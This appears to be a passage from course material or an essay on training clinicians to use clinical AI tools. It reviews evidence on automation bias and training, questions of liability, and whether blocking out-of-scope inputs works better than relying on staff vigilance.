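This session covers one tool, whereas most AI courses cover the subject in general. *How should we train clinicians for artificial intelligence in healthcare?* (Misra, Keane and Hogg, 2024) argues that the British health service needs both kinds of training and proposes who should provide each.

| Who needs it | What they learn | Who teaches it | Main risk |
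|---|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | The basics of clinical AI, in a few hours | Medical and other clinical educators | Quality varies between professions and regions |
| Most clinicians | How to use a particular product and where it goes wrong | The vendor, with help from the hospital | The vendor may not cover local risks |
| Some clinicians | How to choose, introduce and oversee AI in their specialty | Teams of specialists in clinical AI | Vendors or central bodies recruit the few people who have these skills |

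General teaching can correct misunderstandings, such as the belief that clinical AI products keep learning from the patients they see, but a nurse won't learn from it that this month's version of her ward's tool skips scanned pages. Misra and colleagues propose that product training cover the kinds of patient for whom staff should not use the tool and how its errors might show up in their work. This is close to what staff need to know about out-of-scope inputs.

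The proposal relies on vendors to start the product training, partly because the rules for medical devices require them to provide it. But those rules don't cover every language model. They exclude, for example, a general chatbot whose maker doesn't offer it for medical use. A vendor also has little reason to dwell on its product's failures and can't know that the hospital has just opened a children's ward. The hospital should supply the local examples, and the clinicians in the third group are the obvious people to collect them. Misra and colleagues say these clinicians usually start work at least two years before a tool goes live.

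The *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), from the American Medical Association and 21 medical specialty groups, is a good source of questions for the vendor. Its warning signs include vague descriptions of the intended user, no stated exclusions, claims of no notable bias without results for separate groups of patients, and no information about when the tool is more likely to misclassify or fabricate. If the vendor can provide that last piece of information, it would supply much of the material for a training session. The guide covers how to assess a tool before adopting it, though, and gives little help with a doubtful draft once the tool is in use.

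Besides automation bias, AHRQ's brief describes complacency, in which people monitor a reliable system less carefully, and confirmation bias, in which they examine an output less closely because it matches what they already suspect. It also describes how a plausible suggestion can stop a clinician from considering less common diagnoses. Teaching staff about these habits makes sense, but knowing about a bias may not protect them from it.

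### Evidence that training helps

The most informative experiment is from outside medicine. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and analysed the results of 23. An automated assistant detected faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the assistant could fail and told them to check it. For half of the students, the assistant also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the researchers gave feedback to make sure these students knew about the misses.

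In the test after training, the assistant identified the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among students who had only been warned that it could miss faults, 80% missed the tenth too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the assistant missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The students who had only been warned evidently learned more from one real failure than from the warning.

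The training did not carry over to a different kind of error. For the last fault, the assistant gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who rejected the diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory found the reverse pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the assistant was silent.

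This is why the practice drafts in the session above include both false statements and omissions. Someone who has only practiced catching fabrications may not get better at noticing what is missing. But the experiment was small, and the participants were students. They were tested on the same day as the training, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts.

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with Bahner's result if "prevented" means eliminated, since 18% of the students who had experienced misses still missed the fault. But their conclusion does suggest that a lecture on automation bias will achieve little.

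Specific information may help more than a general warning. A presentation for the US National Academies summarises a 2022 review by Wickens, Helton and colleagues of 15 studies of transparency, which includes telling people how automation works and when it fails. Twelve of the studies found that transparency made failures less damaging, and none found that it made them more damaging. The summary doesn't separate information given in training from information shown on screen during work. Still, a specific warning such as "it misses drugs in scanned letters" gives staff something to check, whereas Bahner's students heard only that failures were possible.

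The evidence from clinicians is weaker because most studies had no untrained group. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, every physician had taken a course that included critical evaluation of AI output, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice would have misled untrained physicians more. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another randomised trial, of 60 physicians who already had AI training.

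The 2026 study *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* tested general practitioners and internists before and after a tailored AI course. The doctors scored higher afterwards, but they also had AI to help them on the second test, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the course and the AI. The researchers considered a third group impractical because they thought few people would repeat long tests without getting the course in return. A hospital could avoid that problem by giving everyone the course, but at different times.

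Ordinary experience may not be enough to replace training. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) found that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The physicians saw less information than they would in practice and weren't told whether the AI had been validated. But real patients' outcomes are usually slower and less clear than those in an experiment, so learning on the job could be even harder. This is another reason to show trainees the right answer immediately after each practice draft.

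None of these studies tested whether training helps clinicians notice an out-of-scope input, and no published trial appears to have done so. Research on the wider subject is also thin. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a 2026 review, found 21 relevant sources, only five of which were empirical studies or evaluations of models. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, identified four well-studied factors with clear effects: the clinician's initial attitude to AI, the clinician's expertise, whether the AI explains its recommendations, and whether they are correct. Training in AI was not one of the four. In 10 of 11 studies, initial attitude influenced how readily clinicians accepted the AI's recommendations, so a course that makes staff enthusiastic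 about a tool could make them worse at catching its errors.

### Vigilance and responsibility

A serious objection to relying on training, even if it works, is that people can't stay alert indefinitely for errors that seldom occur. AHRQ warns of complacency for this reason. Time pressure makes the problem worse. Hospitals often buy these tools to save time, but if a draft saves a doctor five minutes and a thorough check takes five, she saves time only by checking less.

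Training can also shift blame to staff, because a hospital that has taught them to check for out-of-scope inputs can treat every missed error as a failure by the person who signed the note. That person usually didn't choose the tool, test it or decide how many patients to see in an hour. According to AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), workflow choices, such as whether radiologists review images once or twice when they use AI, can influence how jurors assign responsibility for a missed diagnosis. The individual radiologist may have had little say in those choices.

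Medical groups disagree about how to divide responsibility for clinical AI. In October 2026, organisations of healthcare providers asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). A later AMA brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Heslin recommends that hospitals state clearly that the treating clinician is responsible for clinical decisions.

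The AMA's division of responsibility seems the fairest, provided that each party answers for what it could have known. A doctor can notice that a note gives an eight-year-old's weight as 52 kg, but she can't know that the vendor never tested the tool on children unless somebody tells her, and she can't hear that an interpreter left out half of her question.

Blocking out-of-scope notes is also safer than relying on staff to notice errors in the output. Suppose a hospital gives its tool 1,000 notes, of which 100 are out of scope, and the tool makes a serious error on 20 of those 100. The table shows how many of the 20 errors would remain in signed notes if the software blocked none of the out-of-scope notes, and if it blocked 80% of them.

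| | Alert staff, who catch 80% of errors | Tired staff, who catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| No block | 4 | 12 |
| Software blocks 80% of out-of-scope notes | 0.8 | 2.4 |

With these figures, tired staff with the block let through fewer errors than alert staff without it. But the block also means that somebody has to write 80 notes by hand, including 64 that the tool would have got right. Local testing could reduce this extra work by showing which kinds of out-of-scope note the tool handles well. Finlayson and colleagues suggest first running a model silently in a new setting, so that the hospital can check its output before any clinician sees it.

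Better displays can also help. The on-screen accuracy ratings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* raised scores even though all the physicians already had AI training. Staff see a display like this while making the decision, so they don't have to remember a course, though they may learn to ignore the display as well.

These measures can't replace staff entirely, because engineers can block only the inputs they have thought of. No one at Michigan had written a rule about a new coronavirus, but the nurses reported that something was wrong. Training is most useful for problems like that and for inputs that software can't recognise, such as an interpreter's omission. If a hospital counts staff review as a safeguard in its safety case, it should measure how many errors staff catch at their normal pace several months after training. If that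 figure is low for a certain kind of patient, the hospital should stop using the tool for those patients, because reminding staff to be careful is unlikely to raise the figure much.
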